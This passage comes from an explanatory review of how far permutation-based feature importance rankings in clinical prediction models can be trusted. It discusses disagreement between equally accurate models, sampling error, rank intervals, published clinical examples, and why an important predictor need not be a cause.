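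They regard 68% as a lower bound, since 20 models can easily miss a moderately unstable pair. But the survey can also overstate instability. By their calculation, a pair that truly changes order in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. A dataset with ten such pairs would have a 54% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why nearly all the larger datasets counted as unstable.

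Most of these experiments used SHAP. When Caraker and colleagues repeated the breast cancer analysis with permutation importance, the rankings were much less stable. Of the 435 pairs, 396 (91%) had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 180 (41%) for SHAP. They attribute the difference to the higher variance of permutation scores. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, and they conclude that collinearity causes the instability under both methods.

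The overlap is weak evidence for that conclusion. If 91% of all pairs are unstable, about 164 of 180 randomly chosen pairs would be unstable. Many of the 30 predictors probably had permutation scores close to zero, because near-duplicates could replace them, and small random changes are enough to reorder such scores. To separate instability in the calculation from disagreement between models, Caraker and colleagues repeated the SHAP calculation on one fixed neural network. They found that 11% of pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across different models. They report no such check for permutation importance, so we can't tell from the 91% how much the models themselves disagreed.

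### Averaging the scores or averaging the models

The theorem no longer applies if an analyst gives up completeness and reports ties. Caraker and colleagues do this by training at least 25 models and averaging each predictor's SHAP score, which gives interchangeable predictors nearly equal averages. This brought the flip rate below 1% in their simulated data.

Averaging worked less well for the perimeter and area of the tumour nuclei. Averages of 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%. The rate fell to zero for averages of 50, but there were only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same.

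The alternative is to average the models' predictions and then calculate importance once, for the combined model. The results can differ substantially. Suppose half the models in the duplicate example use only x₁ and half use only x₂. The scores for x₁ are 2 and 0, so their average is 1. The combined model is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, in which x₁ has an importance of 0.5. In general,

average of the scores = score of the averaged model + 2 × variance of a

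so the more the models disagree, the larger the gap. Both methods correctly report a tie.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, compared averaging models' predictions with averaging their importance scores as ways to estimate how important a predictor would be in the best possible model. Averaging the predictions was clearly better for refitting importance, which compares the losses of two trained models and is distorted by errors in either one. It reduces these errors, which remain when only the scores are averaged. In data on 46,382 UK Biobank volunteers, a combination of ten models predicted body mass index from blood proteins with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for a typical single model. The combination also gave clearer refitting scores to two proteins with known links to insulin and obesity.

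In simulations by Paillard and colleagues, the choice made almost no difference to permutation importance, even though the combined models predicted much better. They explain that the same model makes the predictions before and after shuffling, so much of its error cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

This reassurance does not extend to near-duplicates. Their analysis of permutation importance assumes that every combination of predictor values can occur, which is false for two copies of the same test, and the correlations in their simulations were no higher than 0.3. In the duplicate example, where the correlation is 1, one method gives twice the score of the other. An analyst with strongly correlated predictors should therefore say which average the chart shows.

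### The model that the hospital uses

A hospital may need scores only for the one model it uses. Suppose that model has a = 1, so it relies entirely on x₁. If the feed that supplies x₁ fails, the predictions become useless, but if the feed for x₂ fails, they don't change. The correct scores for planning maintenance are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. An average of 1 for each, or a range from 0 upwards, would be misleading because it describes models the hospital doesn't have. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking, and that the problem arises when someone retrains it or compares it with others.

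This is a good defence of permutation importance as an audit of one model. It means the audit no longer applies once the hospital retrains the model, even if accuracy stays the same. It doesn't justify using the same chart to argue that x₁ matters more than x₂ for predicting the disease, because another researcher with an equally accurate model could find the opposite ranking.

Other good models still matter to a hospital that has not yet chosen one. Dong and Rudin suggest using the Rashomon set to find a model that avoids an unacceptable predictor, such as race in a model that predicts reoffending, with little loss of accuracy. The hospital could do the same to avoid an expensive or unreliable test. In the kidney example, it could stop measuring creatinine and accept an error of 1.04 instead of 1.

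The Rashomon set can also help an auditor who has a model's past predictions but cannot run the model. Fisher and colleagues faced this problem with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. They trained their own models to reproduce the published scores and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and variables that stand in for them were probably not the main factors in the score. That conclusion assumes that at least one of their accurate models relied on those variables to the same degree as COMPAS, which an outsider cannot check.

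## How far importance rankings can be trusted in small samples

The disagreements in the previous section would remain even with unlimited data. Real studies also have sampling error, because different patients would have given different importance scores. In a small study, that error can put predictors in the wrong order even if they are unrelated to one another and one model is clearly the best.

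### Shuffles, test patients and training patients

A feature's importance score varies with how its values are shuffled, which patients are in the test set, and which patients the model was trained on. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) similarly separates the error in scoring one fixed model from the extra variance due to retraining it.

In the drug-level example, the liver test has a coefficient of 0.5 and a true importance of 0.50. Suppose an analyst trains a linear model on 100 patients and calculates importance on another 100. If the measurements and the noise are normally distributed, the three sources contribute roughly these amounts.

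| Source of variation | Standard deviation of the score |
| --- | --- |
| One random shuffle | 0.11 |
| Choice of 100 test patients | 0.12 |
| Choice of 100 training patients | 0.10 |

The score from a single shuffle has a total standard deviation of 0.19, which combines the variation due to shuffling with the variation due to the patients and the model. Averaging 30 shuffles lowers the part due to shuffling to 0.02 and the total to 0.16. Further shuffles barely help, because they reuse the same patients and model. An analyst who ran 1,000 shuffles and used the standard error of their average would report a margin of error of ±0.004, about 40 times too narrow. The standard deviation across shuffles, about 0.11, also understates the uncertainty.

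The training patients matter far more for creatinine, whose true importance is 2.00. The two kidney markers have a correlation of 0.98, so 100 training patients are enough to estimate the sum of their coefficients well, but not each coefficient separately. Creatinine's coefficient has a true value of 1, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.5. Even with unlimited test patients, a model with coefficients of 0.5 for creatinine and 1.5 for cystatin C would give creatinine an importance of 0.5, and a model with the coefficients reversed would give it 4.5.

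### Few events give little information

Many clinical papers measure importance as a drop in AUROC. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of the AUROC itself, meaning the standard deviation it would have over many repeated samples of patients. For an AUROC of A, with m events and n non-events,

variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

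Q₁ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both have a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Q₂ is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than both of two random patients without it. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A).

In a test set with 30 events, 270 non-events and an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. The variance is 22.9 / 8,100 = 0.0028 and the standard error is 0.053, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85. Ten times as many non-events would lower the standard error only to 0.052, but ten times as many events as well would lower it to 0.017. When the outcome is rare, the number of events limits precision much more than the number of patients does.

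Many clinical predictors have an importance of 0.02 or less. Ranking them may still be possible when a single score has a standard error of 0.053, because an importance is the difference between two scores from the same patients. If the test set happens to contain many patients whose outcomes are easy to predict, both scores improve, and much of this luck cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

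In the liver-test example, with 100 test patients, the standard error is 0.14 for the original loss and 0.19 for the loss after shuffling. Because both losses come from the same patients, the standard error of their difference is 0.12. It would be 0.23 if they came from separate groups of patients.

The standard error of the change in AUROC depends on the correlation r between the AUROCs before and after shuffling. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.053, their difference has a standard error of 0.053 × √(2(1 − r)), which is 0.024 if r is 0.9 and 0.011 if r is 0.98. Because r can't be calculated from a published AUROC, the analyst has to estimate the standard error of the difference from the patients' data.

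The standard error of an importance is easy to estimate if the loss is an average over patients. In *A deep learning feature importance test framework for integrating informative high-dimensional biomarkers*, Zou, Xenakis and colleagues (2025) subtract each patient's squared error before shuffling from the same patient's squared error after shuffling. The mean of these differences is the importance, and their spread gives its standard error. (The printed formula gives the variance of one patient's difference, so the analyst still has to divide by the number of patients.) After averaging over many shuffles, this method gives a standard error of 0.11 for the liver test instead of 0.12. The estimate is slightly too small because the method ignores that each patient also supplies values to other patients.

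An AUROC compares pairs of patients rather than averaging over individual patients, so an interval for the importance usually comes from a bootstrap. Each round draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, allowing repeats, and calculates the AUROC in that set before and after shuffling the feature. After perhaps 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. It includes uncertainty from the choice of test patients but not from the choice of training patients, because the model stays the same throughout.

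### When two predictors are in the right order

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, prove a simple rule for comparing two noisy scores. They wrote it for repeated runs of SHAP and of LIME, another method for explaining single predictions, but it applies to any two independent scores. If A has the higher true mean and

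variance of A + variance of B ≤ e × (mean of A − mean of B)²

then A scores higher than B with probability at least 1 − e.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can be far from its mean. The difference A − B has a mean equal to the gap and a variance equal to the sum of the variances of A and B. The scores are in the wrong order only if A − B falls below its mean by at least the gap. By the inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance of A − B divided by the squared gap, which is at most e.

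In scikit-learn's diabetes example, "s5" has an importance of 0.204 and body mass index 0.176, with standard deviations across shuffles of 0.050 and 0.048. The variances sum to 0.0048, about six times the squared gap between the two importances (0.00078), so the rule gives no guarantee that a single shuffle ranks them correctly. Averaging 30 shuffles divides the variances by 30, which reduces their sum to about 0.20 of the squared gap. If the estimated means and variances are correct, the order is then right with probability at least about 80%. Raising that guarantee to 95% would take about 123 shuffles.

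The rule is cautious because it allows for scores with any distribution. If the averages follow bell curves, the probability of getting the right order with 30 shuffles is about 99%. The right order here is the one that unlimited shuffles of this test set would give, which may differ from the order in other patients. If scores from the same patients are correlated, the variance of their difference has to replace the sum of their variances.

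Correlation between predictors can bias rankings in small samples, but sample size matters even when the predictors are uncorrelated. Suppose the drug-level formula also includes a second liver test, unrelated to the other predictors, with a coefficient of 0.4. Its importance is 0.32, and that of the first liver test is 0.50. The table gives the approximate probability that a study ranks the two tests correctly when importance is averaged over many shuffles.

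| Patients in each of the training and test sets | Only test patients vary | Training and test patients vary | Guarantee from the rule when both vary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 80% | 74% | none |
| 100 | 88% | 82% | none |
| 300 | 98% | 94% | 59% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 88% |

These figures are for models that predict a measured drug level. A yes-or-no outcome with few events carries less information per patient, so a clinical risk model would usually need more patients to do as well.

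Ranking many predictors is harder than ranking two. To separate the top five of ten predictors from the rest, all 25 pairs of a top-five predictor and a lower-ranked one must be in the right order. Conti and colleagues add up the allowed errors for these pairs, so with e = 0.01 for each pair, the guarantee for the whole top five is only 75%.

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) give each predictor a range of ranks instead of a single rank. They use SHAP scores from a model of bicycle rentals to show how unstable a ranking can be. Of 1,000 samples of 50 observations each, 69.4% produced one order of the predictors and 29.1% produced another, with month and working day in different places.

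The method compares every pair of predictors with a paired t-test, using a stricter threshold for significance because ten predictors make 90 one-sided comparisons and some would otherwise be significant by chance. A predictor's best possible rank is one place below all the predictors that are significantly more important, and its worst is one place above all those that are significantly less important. For example, if the tests put lactate above age, urea and sodium but can't separate those three, lactate's interval is rank 1 alone and the others each have an interval of 2 to 4. The intervals are designed to contain all the true ranks at once with 95% confidence, so a reader can pick out the top predictors afterwards without making the intervals invalid.

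T-tests and confidence intervals for permutation importance can use either one score per shuffle or one score per patient. Intervals based on one score per shuffle reflect only the randomness of shuffling, so an analyst can make them arbitrarily narrow by shuffling more often. Intervals based on one score per patient reflect the choice of test patients. Both treat the model as fixed, so neither includes the variation that would come from training it on different patients.

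Neuhof and Benjamini also report that a simpler approach, bootstrapping the ranks directly, gives intervals that fail to contain the true ranks. This is probably because the resampled datasets centre on the observed ranking, which already contains sampling error. If ten useless predictors are tied in true importance, their order in one sample is due to chance, but the bootstrap will tend to reproduce part of that order.

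### Evidence from clinical studies

Kemik, Gören and colleagues (2026), in *Externally validated explainable machine learning for postoperative recurrence prediction in early-stage NSCLC*, predicted whether lung cancer would return after surgery. Only 52 of their 723 patients had a recurrence. A standard sample-size calculation required 181 recurrences for a model with ten predictors and 398 for one with all 22 candidate predictors. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the patients into five groups and tests a model on each group after training it on the other four. Each test group had about ten recurrences. At the study's average AUROC of 0.70, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of almost 0.10 for each group's AUROC.

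FEV1/FVC, a breathing-test result that measures airway obstruction, ranked second by SHAP. Kemik and colleagues then calculated permutation importance in each of the five folds. Its mean importance was −0.001 (standard deviation 0.012), which put it eighth of ten. They concluded that the apparent importance of FEV1/FVC was not stable across resampling and treated it as a hypothesis for further study.

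Their caution is justified, but instability isn't the only explanation. SHAP ignores the outcomes, so FEV1/FVC could have ranked highly by changing the predictions in every fold without improving them, like age in the four-patient example. Its average was almost the same in patients with a recurrence (74.0%) and without one (73.3%). It was also missing for 30 of the 52 patients with a recurrence, so the model used values estimated from their other data. Comparing SHAP ranks between folds would show whether the SHAP ranking was unstable.

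A feature's importance scores can also be consistent when much of its data is missing. Tumour necrosis was among the most consistent predictors across folds, but Kemik and colleagues point out that only 15 of the 52 patients with a recurrence had a recorded result for it.

Yadalam (2026), in *PerioTwin-DeltaCRED*, predicted which of 500 patients with gum disease would respond poorly to treatment. A logistic regression trained on 300 of the patients had an AUROC of 0.69 on 100 test patients, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.80. Yadalam ranked the predictors by permutation importance on the test patients, then checked the ranking by repeating the procedure on 100 resamples of the training patients and counting how often each predictor was in the top five.

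| Place in the published ranking | Predictor | Importance | In the top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Attachment loss before treatment | 0.082 | 93% |
| 2 | Stage II disease | 0.058 | 92% |
| 3 | Added laser therapy | 0.021 | 57% |
| 4 | Stage IV disease | 0.017 | 49% |
| 5 | Diabetes | 0.014 | 1% |
| 10 | Stage III disease | 0.005 | 30% |

The top two places in the ranking are fairly stable, but the rest are not. Diabetes ranked fifth but made the top five in only 1 of 100 resamples, while the predictor ranked tenth did so in 30.

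The published figures also imply that a predictor outside the top ten ranked in the top five in most resamples. Each resample has five top-five places, so the percentages for all predictors should total 500%. The ten published percentages total 382%, leaving 118% for the other predictors. Yadalam also gives 75% as the average of the five highest percentages, which is possible only if one of the unlisted predictors had about 84%. It may have been pocket depth, which has a correlation of 0.83 with attachment loss. A stability check should therefore list every predictor, including those with low scores in the main analysis.

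In Yadalam's importance chart, the order of the predictors below the top two matters little, because together those seven added no measurable benefit. A model using disease stage alone had an AUROC of 0.704, and one using stage and attachment loss had 0.714, compared with 0.692 for the model using all nine predictors. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Importance rankings can be unstable even with hundreds of events. In *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores*, Aich, Hewage and Murshed (2025) used data on 1,363 women with breast cancer, 325 of whom died of it within five years. They shuffled each predictor five times in each of five folds, which gave 25 importance scores per predictor. They called a predictor stable if at least 80% of its scores were positive and their 2.5th percentile was above zero. Age was the only clinical predictor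 that met both criteria, and none of the 489 genes did.

| Predictor | Mean drop in AUROC | 2.5th to 97.5th percentile | Positive scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nottingham Prognostic Index | 0.020 | −0.002 to 0.037 | 23 of 25 |
| Tumour size | 0.016 | −0.003 to 0.034 | 22 of 25 |
| Age at diagnosis | 0.013 | 0.002 to 0.025 | 24 of 25 |

This rule is stricter than it looks because the 2.5th percentile of 25 scores lies between the lowest and the second lowest, so a predictor with two scores at or below zero always fails. Age and the top-ranked Nottingham index had different results because of a single score. The index also combines tumour size, grade and lymph nodes, which were separate predictors in the same model, so the model could get some of the same information from them. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is unimportant. Aich and colleagues warn that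 the 25 scores are not independent and that their range is not a confidence interval.

The result for the genes is more convincing, because their scores were small and the permutation and impurity rankings barely agreed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.14, and their top-20 lists shared eight genes. Aich and colleagues discuss the known biology of some highly ranked genes but state that this biology doesn't make them stable predictors.

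Missing data can also change a ranking. Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026), in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, randomly deleted values from the records of 568 patients with blood in their urine. With 30% of values deleted, six of a gradient boosting model's original top ten predictors were still in its top ten. As more values were deleted, years of smoking fell from third place to outside the top ten, then rose to ninth and then second. The importance scores were in the hundreds, so they were not drops in accuracy from shuffling, and the researchers were promoting their own alternative. The study still shows that a ranking can depend on which values are missing.

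Rankings can be very stable when samples are large and predictors differ clearly. In *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits*, Cho, Chen and Wallraven (2026) used questionnaires from 18,062 people scored on five traits and 44,324 scored on 15. They combined five kinds of model with four ways of balancing the two groups, and SHAP and permutation importance gave highly stable rankings across all 20 combinations. The study was not clinical, and it doesn't measure sampling error directly because it varied the models instead of the people. Its conditions should also favour stable rankings, since the average differences between men and women on the five traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 standard deviations and even the smaller test set had about 1,800 people.

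### Retraining the model on resampled patients

To include variation from the choice of training patients, the analyst has to retrain the model. In *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the R programming language, the user supplies an untrained model and a plan for splitting the data. The package trains a new model for each split, calculates importance and averages the results. The average describes the training procedure, so it doesn't suit an audit of one fixed model.

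The spread between splits is also misleading without a correction. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share 75% of their patients, so their models resemble each other more than models from separate studies would. Ewald and colleagues describe corrected intervals that allow for this overlap. A common correction, by Nadeau and Bengio, replaces the usual variance of an average over k splits, s²/k, with

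s² × (1/k + test patients / training patients)

where s is the standard deviation across splits. For five folds, the factor in brackets is 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 instead of 0.20, so the standard error is 1.5 times as large.

For FEV1/FVC in the lung cancer study, the 95% interval is about −0.016 to 0.014 without the correction and −0.023 to 0.021 with it. The data are compatible with no importance, but also with a drop in performance of 0.02, so they don't strongly support ranking FEV1/FVC either second or eighth. Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for repeated random splits, so it is only approximate for cross-validation folds.

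Repeating the splits does not make up for having too few patients. If an analyst splits the data 100 times into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, the uncorrected standard error is 0.1s, but the corrected one is 0.71s, because the second term in the formula stays at 0.5 however many splits there are. xplainfi offers the correction only when it retrains the model, because the method needs results from several splits.

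An analyst who resamples patients with replacement should test each model only on patients left out of its training sample. Otherwise the same patient can appear in both the training and test data.

### P-values from shuffled outcomes

A method by Altmann and colleagues (2010) tests whether an importance score is higher than chance would produce. As Ewald and colleagues describe it, the analyst shuffles the outcomes among the patients and trains a new model on the altered data. This breaks the links between the predictors and the outcome but keeps the predictors' links to one another. The analyst then calculates the importance scores and repeats the process many times. The p-value is roughly the proportion of these chance scores that are at least as high as the real one.

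Comparing a predictor's importance score with its scores in models trained on shuffled outcomes can correct for some predictors scoring higher than others by chance, for example because they have many categories. But a small p-value doesn't confirm a predictor's rank, because the test compares its score with chance and not with the scores of other predictors. It also doesn't show that the predictor adds anything to the others. A near-copy of a useful blood test could easily beat the chance scores, because the model trained on the real outcomes can split the blood test's signal between the two copies, and the models trained on shuffled outcomes have no real signal to split.

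Testing many predictors takes a lot of computing. With 489 genes and an overall error rate of 5%, the simplest correction for multiple testing requires a p-value of about 0.0001 for each gene. An analyst needs almost 10,000 retrained models to get a p-value that small by counting chance scores, but can use fewer by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of those scores.

### Rankings that change when a predictor is removed

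A ranking can be stable and still be wrong, because a measure with a consistent bias can produce the same error every time. In a 2011 letter on random forests, Calle and Urrea reported that small changes to the data altered permutation rankings more than impurity rankings. Nicodemus replied the same year that impurity rankings were sensitive to correlation between predictors and to how common each category was, and so could be spurious.

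Oka and Takefuji (2026), in *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, use an unusually strict definition of stability. They ranked 1,936 measurements from 705 patients with breast cancer, 94 of whom had died. They then deleted the top-ranked measurement, ran the method again and called it inconsistent unless those in places 2 to 20 had each moved up exactly one place. They argue that a ranking that changes a lot after such a small alteration may reflect noise instead of biology.

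Linear regression, the lasso, random forests and gradient boosting all failed. Oka and Takefuji used coefficients and built-in tree scores rather than permutation importance, but the same argument would apply to it.

Deleting the top predictor is not a small alteration, and the order of the others can change for good reason. Suppose the drug-level formula is

drug level = 1.3 × creatinine + 0.7 × cystatin C + liver test + noise

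with the same correlation of 0.98 between the kidney markers. With unlimited data, a linear model learns the formula exactly.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Importance | Coefficient without creatinine | Importance without creatinine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creatinine | 1.3 | 3.38 | deleted | deleted |
| Liver test | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Cystatin C | 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.97 | 7.79 |

Cystatin C moves from last place to first because it is the new model's only source of information about the kidneys. The change involves no sampling error, and each ranking correctly describes its own model. Under Oka and Takefuji's rule, the method would still count as inconsistent, whether it ranked features by coefficient or by permutation importance.

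Two methods passed the test. One ranks measurements by their variance, and the other ranks them by their rank correlation with survival. Both score each measurement separately, so deleting one cannot change another's score, and they would pass on any dataset, including random numbers. The variance ranking doesn't even use the survival data, and it would change if a laboratory reported a result in different units.

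Oka and Takefuji also note that the variance ranking produced the most accurate predictions. A random forest using the top 20 measurements from that ranking was right for 88.6% of patients, but predicting that everyone survived would have been right for 86.7%. The forest identified only 23% of the patients who died.

Oka and Takefuji's broader conclusion, that accuracy doesn't ensure a stable ranking, agrees with the clinical studies above. A better test for noise would keep every column and change the patients. They could have done this by comparing the lists of top 20 measurements they had already selected in each fold when they measured accuracy. The comparison would have shown how much each ranking depended on the patients.

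## Whether an important predictor is a cause

A ranking could be the same in every sample of patients and still not show what causes the disease, because shuffling changes the model's input, not the patient. When an analyst replaces a patient's lactate value with someone else's, the prediction may change, but the patient's blood and recorded outcome stay the same. Fisher and colleagues note that permutation importance measures how changing the data affects the model's performance, while researchers in causal inference usually want to know how changing a variable would affect outcomes in nature.

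### Two causal stories behind the same data

Suppose a blood marker B is higher in patients who are more severely ill, and severity S also increases organ damage Y. Nobody has measured severity. In this constructed example

B = S + u and Y = S + e

where S, u and e are unrelated to one another, S and u each have a variance of 1, and e has a variance of 0.5. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the predictor and the outcome. The marker itself does no harm.

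The best prediction of Y from the marker is 0.5 × B. Its error, 0.5S − 0.5u + e, has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1. After shuffling, the prediction is unrelated to the outcome, so the mean squared error is the variance of Y plus the variance of the prediction, 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Shuffling doubles the loss, but a drug that lowered B by 2 units would lower every patient's predicted damage by 1 without changing the actual damage.

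No model can predict Y from B more accurately than this one, so a better model would not help. The model has only one input, so shuffling can't create impossible combinations of inputs. Conditional shuffling gives the same score as ordinary shuffling, and refitting without B raises the loss from 1 to 1.5. In the null importance framework, the marker is statistically relevant but causally irrelevant.

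The second example has a real cause. Salt intake T raises blood pressure M, and blood pressure increases artery damage Y:

M = 0.5 × T + v and Y = M + e

Salt (T) has a variance of 2, while v and e each have a variance of 0.5. Each extra unit of salt adds 0.5 to the damage, entirely through blood pressure (M), which is therefore a mediator. If the model includes blood pressure, the best prediction is M. Salt adds no further information, so the model does not use it, and its importance is zero even though it affects the damage. If the model leaves out blood pressure, the best prediction is 0.5 × T, and shuffling salt raises the loss from 1 to 2.

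The marker gave the same result because the two examples have the same variances and covariances. If all the variables follow bell curves, a table of B, S and Y would be statistically indistinguishable from a table of T, M and Y, however many patients they contained.

| Causal story | Importance without the third variable | Importance with the third variable | Effect of raising the predictor by 1 |
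| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity causes both the marker and the damage | 1 | 0 | none |
| Salt raises blood pressure, which causes damage | 1 | 0 | damage rises by 0.5 |

Any measure that uses only the data and the model has to give the marker and salt the same score, so it can't show which of them is a cause. For the score to reflect causation, the analyst would have to include severity in the first model and leave blood pressure out of the second, and would need knowledge from outside the data to make that choice.

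Including severity is also difficult because hospitals measure it imperfectly. Suppose the model includes a severity score equal to S plus an error with a variance of 1. The marker's importance then falls from 1 to 0.44, and its conditional importance is 0.33. Both are well above zero, although the marker still has no effect.

### When importance does measure treatment effects

The strongest case for a causal reading is a result that Fisher and colleagues call Proposition 19. It concerns a treatment that each patient either receives or doesn't, and a model that also uses baseline measurements, such as age. The treatment effect is the difference between a patient's outcome with the treatment and the same patient's outcome without it. The result holds for squared error under three conditions:

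- The model gives the true average outcome for every combination of treatment and baseline measurements.
- Among patients with the same baseline measurements, treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. In other words, there is no unmeasured confounding.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.

If p is the proportion of patients who receive the treatment, the importance is then

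p(1 − p) × (A₁ + A₀)

where A₁ is the average squared treatment effect for the kinds of patient who received the treatment, and A₀ is the same average for those who did not. Fisher and colleagues give the ratio form, which divides this quantity by the variation in outcome that the model can't predict and adds 1.

The formula holds because a shuffle changes a patient's treatment in the table only if the donor had the other treatment, which happens with probability 1 − p for treated patients and p for untreated ones. Since the model is correct, the prediction then changes by exactly the treatment effect for that kind of patient. The rest of the error is random noise unrelated to this change, so the expected squared error rises by the square of the effect.

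If the treatment has the same effect, d, in everyone, its importance is 2p(1 − p)d², which depends on p, the proportion of patients treated.

| Patients treated | Importance when the effect is 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.500 |
| 20% | 0.320 |
| 5% | 0.095 |
| 100% | 0 |

The treatment has the same effect on each patient in every row, but its importance is about a fifth as large when 5% of patients are treated as when 50% are. A treatment with half the effect, given to half the patients, would have an importance of 0.125 and rank above the stronger treatment given to 5%. A hospital that used this ranking to decide which treatment to expand would pick the weaker one.

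*Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (Khan, Saarela and Kustra, 2025) extends the result to treatments with several levels and to continuous ones. With several levels, the importance adds up the squared difference in outcome between every pair of levels, weighted by how common both are. Suppose 80% of patients take no drug, 15% take a low dose that changes the outcome by 1, and 5% take a high dose that changes it by 2. The importance is 0.575. Of this, 0.56 comes from comparing each dose with no drug and only 0.015 from comparing the doses with each other, so the score shows almost nothing about whether the high dose is worth using instead of the low one.

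Squaring also hides the direction of an effect, so a treatment that prevents deaths can have the same importance as one that causes them. Khan and colleagues treat squaring as an advantage because effects in opposite directions can't cancel. In one of their simulations, a predictor raised the outcome by 2 per unit in half the cases and lowered it by 2 per unit in the rest. Its average effect was zero, but its true importance was 8.00, the same as that of a predictor that lowered the outcome by 2 per unit in every case. Importance can therefore identify a predictor whose effects average to zero, but it can't show that the predictor helps some patients and harms others.

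These conditions are hard to meet. The marker example meets the first, since its model is the best possible, but fails the second because severity is unmeasured. The salt example also fails the second when the model includes blood pressure, because blood pressure is a result of salt intake, not a baseline measurement. Molnar and colleagues write that interpreting a model should give insight into the data-generating process if the model approximates that process well enough. They also list unjustified causal interpretation among the common pitfalls, and the marker example shows that this pitfall remains even when the model is excellent.

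In practice, nobody can confirm that a trained model gives the true average outcomes, and correlated predictors can make it extrapolate. Proposition 19 is still useful because it states what someone has to defend before calling an importance score causal. It covers only the treatment, so each of the other predictors on the chart would need the same argument made separately.

### Consequences of the disease

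A strong predictor may be a result of the disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a simplified example in which patients eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

The diabetes variable is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the others. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast has a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Neither is related to diabetes.

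The best model ranks patients by glucose minus 0.4 × carbohydrate, which removes breakfast's contribution to the reading. Its AUROC, calculated from the formula, is 0.998. Shuffling glucose lowers this to 0.5, so glucose is extremely important, but in this example it is only a sign of diabetes. Shuffling carbohydrate lowers the AUROC to about 0.95. Carbohydrate neither causes nor results from diabetes here, and it can't predict diabetes by itself. Its importance is about 0.05 because the model uses it to correct the glucose reading for breakfast.

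Among patients with the same glucose reading, the model also predicts a lower risk for those who ate more, because a large breakfast would explain a high reading. A reader could mistake this for evidence that breakfast protects against diabetes. This error is called collider bias. Two unrelated causes, here breakfast and diabetes, become associated once an analysis takes their common effect, glucose, into account.

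Martin and Haufe study Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, but argue that the problem extends to other methods that use only the data and the model. Their proposed version of Shapley values uses a causal diagram and, in this example, gives carbohydrate no importance. Measuring each predictor's association with the outcome separately would also avoid the bias but, as they point out, would miss predictors that matter only in combination.

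Hospital records often contain consequences of disease. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 77 studies with 98 models that predict or detect infections of surgical wounds. Among the black-box models whose developers named an explanation method, 27 used SHAP and seven used permutation importance. In the models that detect several types of existing infection together, 22 of the 83 top-ranked features were clinical interventions and another 18 were administrative codes.

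A predictor can help detect infections without causing them. For example, a prescription for antibiotics after surgery is good evidence that a doctor suspected an infection, but withholding the antibiotics would not prevent the infection. Sun and colleagues warn that administrative codes may record the diagnosis and treatment of the infection itself, which is a form of leakage. Most studies that used these codes gave little information about the codes' timing.

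Sun and colleagues conclude that readers should treat importance as association, because most of the models came from observational data. They worry that clinicians will mistake characteristics nobody can change for targets of treatment. The rankings may not be reliable even as a guide to association, because the reviewers judged 95 of the 97 model evaluations to have a high risk of bias.

### Treatments and habits as predictors

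Reading a predictor as a cause does the most harm when the predictor is something a doctor or patient could change. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) addresses this problem and covers three common ways of handling treatment in a prediction model: including it as a predictor, restricting the data to treated or untreated patients, and ignoring it. Its examples concern predicted risks and coefficients, not permutation importance, but an importance score for the same predictor would come from the same associations.

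The first example is PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, takes medication for high blood pressure and has a systolic pressure of 120, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes only the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues think the likely reason is confounding. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, lead doctors to prescribe the medication and also raise the risk of heart disease. An importance chart would give the medication a positive score without showing that the model associates it with more disease, so a reader could take the score as confirmation that the drug works.

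Similarly, in a model of covid-19 deaths fitted to the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, current smokers had a lower estimated hazard of death than non-smokers. The researchers warned against a causal interpretation, but some policy-makers initially took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

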